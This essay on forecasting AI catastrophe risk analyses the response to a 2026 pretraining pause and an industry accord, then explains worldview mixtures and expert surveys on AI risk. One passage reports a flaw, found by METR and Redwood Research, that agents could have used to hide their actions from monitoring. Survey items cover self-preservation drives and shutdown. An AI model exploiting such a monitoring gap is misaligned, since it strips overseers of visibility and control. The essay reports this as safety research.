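These events count against the strongest versions of the view that humanity will not pay attention to the danger. People did not forget the news, and the heads of the leading companies publicly agreed that they should slow down. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that no event before the end would make it common knowledge that it was time to act on AI and socially acceptable to do so. By autumn 2026 it was clearly acceptable for an AI executive to call for action, although the American president still disagreed.

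Barnett's forecast about deception rules, which doesn't resolve until 2035, has less support so far. The accord commits companies to monitoring and audits, but it is voluntary, and Trump chose it over legislation.

It is much harder to learn whether the response was well aimed, because that requires comparing responses at different levels of danger. 2026 provides only one case, and nobody knows its true level of danger. The arithmetic is simpler if we treat the 80% and 20% in the example as chances that people remove the whole risk, which leaves the totals unchanged. Suppose someone thinks society's response is equally likely to be well aimed or badly aimed, and then sees an adequate response. If they think high and low danger are equally likely, an adequate response has a 50% chance under both patterns, so they learn nothing about the link. If they are 80% sure that the danger is high, an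 adequate response has a 68% chance under the well-aimed pattern and a 32% chance under the badly aimed one. Their probability that society's response is well aimed should then rise from 50% to 68%.

Even that small update assumes that the response is adequate, which is far from clear. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Six weeks is roughly 6% to 12% of that time. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, so six weeks would lower it by about 0.1 points. A week gained late may be worth more than one gained early, but Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, so the next generation of models may be delayed by less than six weeks.

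The episode is also weak evidence of how society would respond to hidden danger, because it became public through damage to outsiders. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. If agents had successfully exploited such a flaw, there might have been no letter, pause or accord.

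Competition influenced the response. Trump gave it as a reason to keep going, while Amodei wanted to slow down without letting China overtake the United States. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as explaining that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race, even as it encourages them to copy its safety practices. If so, Anthropic increases D while contributing to M.

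The delay didn't obviously hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The rise therefore can't show that investors reward restraint.

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. A delay that grows with the problems the company finds would be a small example of a well-aimed response. But Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Outsiders couldn't tell whether an extension was due to a worrying discovery or ordinary slow progress, unless evaluators inside the company were free to publish what they saw.

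## Treating forecasters as holders of rival worldviews

People who disagree about how society would respond to dangerous AI often disagree about takeoff speed as well, as Barnett and Yudkowsky do. An analyst can allow for this by treating each coherent set of beliefs as a package. She describes a few such worldviews, works out the full risk of catastrophe under each one, and averages the results, using weights that reflect how likely she thinks each worldview is to be right. This is a worldview mixture:

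P(catastrophe) = Σ wₖ × P(catastrophe | worldview k is right)

The weights, wₖ, add up to 100%. In a staged model, she multiplies the steps within each worldview before she averages anything.

Statisticians use a similar structure to sort people by their questionnaire answers. *Regularized Latent Class Analysis for Polytomous Item Responses* describes a latent class model, in which each person belongs to one of several unobserved groups. Within a group, answers to different questions are independent, so the probability of a set of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The model averages these products across groups, weighted by group size. All the dependence between answers therefore comes from not knowing each person's group. A worldview mixture can drop the independence assumption, as long as the analyst uses conditional probabilities for the steps within each worldview.

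The main alternative is to give each step its own probability distribution and join the distributions with correlations between pairs of steps. Six steps make 15 pairs, and few experts could supply 15 sensible correlations. Even correct correlations wouldn't determine the probability that every step happens. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance and no two are correlated. If the events are fully independent, all three happen 12.5% of the time. If the third instead happens exactly when both or neither of the first two happen, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three happen 25% of the time.

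Pairwise correlations work better when different steps are linked for different reasons. A fast takeoff might leave less time to fix alignment and to pass laws, while commercial pressure might increase both the incentive to build AI and the temptation to deploy it early. A mixture of only two worldviews would have to represent both links as one contrast between optimists and pessimists.

### Two people and six steps

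A commenter on Bates's essay used an extreme example to criticise his mixing of different people's answers. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, so her overall risk is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Bjorn gives each step a 99% chance, so his is 0.99⁶, or 94%. If one of them is right about everything and the analyst has no idea which, the risk is the average of the two overall figures, 47%.

If she averages their answers at each step instead, every step gets 54.5%, and the total is 0.545⁶, or about 2.6%. Drawing each answer at random from one person or the other gives the same figure on average. Of the 64 equally likely combinations, only one uses Bjorn's answer at all six steps, and it supplies 1.5 of the 2.6 percentage points.

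The 47% is correct if a single underlying fact determines who is right at every step. If each step instead depends on a separate fact, finding Bjorn right about the first gives no reason to trust him about the second, and the correct figure is 2.6%. The commenter thought the first case was more realistic, because such a consistent difference probably comes from two different models of the world.

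An analyst who isn't sure whether one person is right about all six steps or the steps are separate can average the two cases. If she gives the first case a 10% chance, her total is 7.1%, nearly three times the 2.6% she would get by treating the steps as separate. At even odds it is about 25%. A small chance that one person is right about every step can therefore account for most of the estimate.

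Bates replied that the best single summary was 0.4%, which comes from taking the geometric mean of the two totals' odds. He objected that the arithmetic mean treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%, which is wrong by several orders of magnitude. He is right, but the error matters little if the aim is to estimate the overall risk. If Aida had said 1%, the average would have been 47.6% instead of 47.1%. The exact size of her estimate matters only to someone who has already ruled out Bjorn's view. Bates's stronger objection was that any single figure would mislead here, since neither Aida nor Bjorn believes anything close to 47%.

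### How a mixture learns

To update a mixture on new evidence, the analyst multiplies each worldview's weight by the probability of the observed event under that worldview, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views. Under the first, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. Under the second, the figures are 20% and 2%. Within each view, the risk does not depend on when AGI arrives.

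| | Now | If AGI arrives by 2030 | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the first view | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Weight on the second view | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Combined risk of catastrophe | 26% | 40.4% | 11.6% |

If AGI arrives early, her estimate rises from 26% to about 40%, even though the risk doesn't depend on the date in either view. It rises because the people who expected early AGI now look more credible, and they were also the ones who thought it dangerous. As with the treaty considered earlier, delaying AGI until after 2030 would leave the risk at 26% instead of lowering it to 11.6%.

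The same rule applies to real forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned participant Yael gave METR's finding about self-copying AI roughly twice the probability that the sceptic Blake did. Someone who trusted them equally would start with a risk estimate of about 12% and should raise it to about 21% if METR made the finding. That increase is larger, in percentage points, than either Yael or Blake expected to make.

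### Field's survey of AI experts

A mixture has to be built from worldviews, and Field looked for them among people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field based the statements on objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

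Field found two sets of beliefs, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. Five of the nine statements define these sets. The last three columns give average agreement.

| Statement | View | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
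| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Many respondents didn't know AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, including self-preservation. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in that answer.

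The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, or methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The answers fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if people who were already worried then read more about safety. The safety researchers, who know the ideas and are worried, also account for part of the pattern. Their average ratings are all exact sevenths, so there were probably only seven of them. If so, their average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to roughly 22%. Field's reading experiment,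 though small, also does not support the unfamiliarity explanation, since reading about the dangers barely changed anyone's opinion.

### Two camps or one scale

The result of a mixture depends heavily on whether people really divide into camps. If opinion in the six-step example were instead spread evenly between Aida's 10% and Bjorn's 99%, with each person giving the same answer at every step, the average total would be 15%, not 47%. The average is lower because totals fall steeply as answers drop below Bjorn's. Someone who gives every step 75% has a total of only 18%.

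Field's analysis grouped statements, not people, so it can't show whether respondents form two separate camps or fall along a single scale from unworried to worried. It linked two statements whenever the answers to them had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25, and either pattern would produce such links.

*A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a paper about survey data, uses a simulation to show how misleading correlations can be. The simulation generated 200 sets of answers to ten questions from four groups, each with its own habits of answering. A statistical model with one continuous scale fitted the answers perfectly, although the simulation contained no such scale.

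*A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) gives criteria that go beyond correlation. Groups are like categories if the members of each are alike and the groups differ in kind, and like parts of a scale if members vary within each group and the groups differ only in degree.

Field's published figures fit a scale somewhat better than they fit separate worldviews. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both, provided that the same people answered the two questions. These answers are compatible, but the first belongs to the agent view and the second to the tool view. Safety researchers differed greatly from the other respondents on whether we can turn AI off, but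 by only about a third of a point on the central belief of the agent view, that self-preservation drives will emerge.

Even if two camps exist, few people may hold all of either camp's beliefs. Consider a model with two camps of equal size, in which people give yes-or-no answers that are independent within each camp. If 75% of one camp and 25% of the other agree with each of five statements, the correlation between any two answers is 0.25, the weakest that Field counted. Only 24% of people would then give all five answers typical of their camp. With a much stronger correlation of 0.64, the share would still be just 59%.

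The wording may also have helped to create the two views. All three tool statements are reassuring and both agent statements are alarming, so a respondent who tends to agree with whatever they read would strengthen the links within each view and weaken the opposition between them. *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* had this problem. It compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, with lower scores being better. The model with two scales scored best, at 5676.1, compared with 5723.5 for one scale and 5733.1 for three groups. However, the two scales largely separated the questions by the direction of their wording, so the second scale may not have measured a separate attitude.

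Psychologists studying other subjects have tested whether people fall into distinct categories or vary along a continuum, and they have usually found a continuum. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues reviewed 317 findings from 183 articles, mostly about personality and mental illness, and findings that supported a continuum outnumbered those that supported categories by five to one. Beliefs about AI could be an exception, since people may pick up several of them at once from the same essays and colleagues. But correlated answers alone don't show that forecasters fall into two camps.

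### Mixed views, weights and missing middles

Critics of worldview mixtures can point out that many people don't fit the packages. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many of them held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey by Luye Bao and co-authors, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's social risks and benefits. The largest group, at 41%, saw both as high.

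An analyst can deal with this by adding the missing combinations. In the example with two views of AGI, she might give the original views 35% each and add two more at 15% each, one with early AGI and a low risk, the other with late AGI and a high risk. Her overall risk estimate is still 26%, but it now rises only to 32% if AGI arrives by 2030. If she gives all four views 25% each, her risk estimate doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

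The right division depends on whether the beliefs tend to be true or false together, not on whether the same people hold them. If early dates and high risk estimates go together only because of a gloomy mood, like the general factor of doom that Heninger suspected, an accurate forecast of the date is little evidence about the danger. She could also avoid choosing packages of beliefs by treating each respondent as a separate worldview. Bates in effect did this when he kept each person's answers together and got 17.3%.

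The weights are harder to defend. Each view could be weighted by the share of experts who hold it, but that share depends on what the experts are asked. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. But in the newer of the AI Impacts surveys discussed earlier, 51% of those asked about extinction or similar disempowerment gave it at least a 10% chance.

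Both results can be accurate, because someone may see a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. But using them as weights would produce very different estimates of the combined risk. In the AGI example, the combined risk would be 3.4% if the more dangerous view had a weight of 3%, and 26.5% if it had a weight of 51%.

Probability theory doesn't determine the weights, but an analyst who avoids worldviews still has to choose some. If she averages everyone's answers at each step, she gives Aida as much weight as Bjorn at the sixth step, even though that step assumes that five events Aida thought unlikely have happened. A mixture at least makes the choice of weights visible. Every ten points of weight that she moves from Aida to Bjorn add 9.4 percentage points to the total risk, so she can publish the risk under each worldview and let readers apply their own weights.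 Track records can improve the weights, but only where the worldviews disagree about something that people can soon observe.

A mixture of a few views can also be inaccurate because it leaves out the middle. If opinion is spread evenly between Aida and Bjorn, a mixture of just those two gives 47%, while the true average is 15%. Adding a third person halfway between them lowers the result only to 32%, because most of the error comes from using the two ends of the scale to represent everyone near them. If the analyst instead divides the scale into thirds and uses the midpoint of each (about 25%, 54.5% and 84%), the mixture gives 13%. An analyst can easily rely too much on the extremes, because the people who explain their views most fully may also hold the most extreme ones.

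### Testing for worldviews in individual answers

A better test than Field's would need several hundred people and each person's full set of answers about AI timelines, takeoff, alignment, society's response and catastrophe. Researchers should word each statement reassuringly for a random half of respondents and alarmingly for the rest, to separate people's beliefs from a habit of agreeing with statements.

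Researchers could then fit rival models to the same people's answers, as *The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems* did with four large samples. One model sorts people only into groups and treats differences within a group as random error, another places them only on continuous scales, and a hybrid sorts them into groups whose members also differ by degree. The best model should predict the answers of people whose data were not used to fit it.

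As a simpler check, researchers could sort people into camps by whether they think AI will have its own goals, then compare members' other answers within each camp. If the camps are real, members who are unusually worried about takeoff should be no more worried than other members about society's response. If people instead differ along a single scale of worry, those members should be more worried about society's response too.

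Neither method shows what a middling answer means. A respondent who says 54.5% might hold a moderate view, or she might be undecided between Aida's view and Bjorn's. Researchers can find out which by asking her to suppose that the earlier steps have happened. If she is undecided, she should raise her answer to 91% for the second step and 98% for the third, because each step that happens is evidence for Bjorn's view. If she holds a moderate view and sees no connection between the steps, she should keep saying 54.5%.
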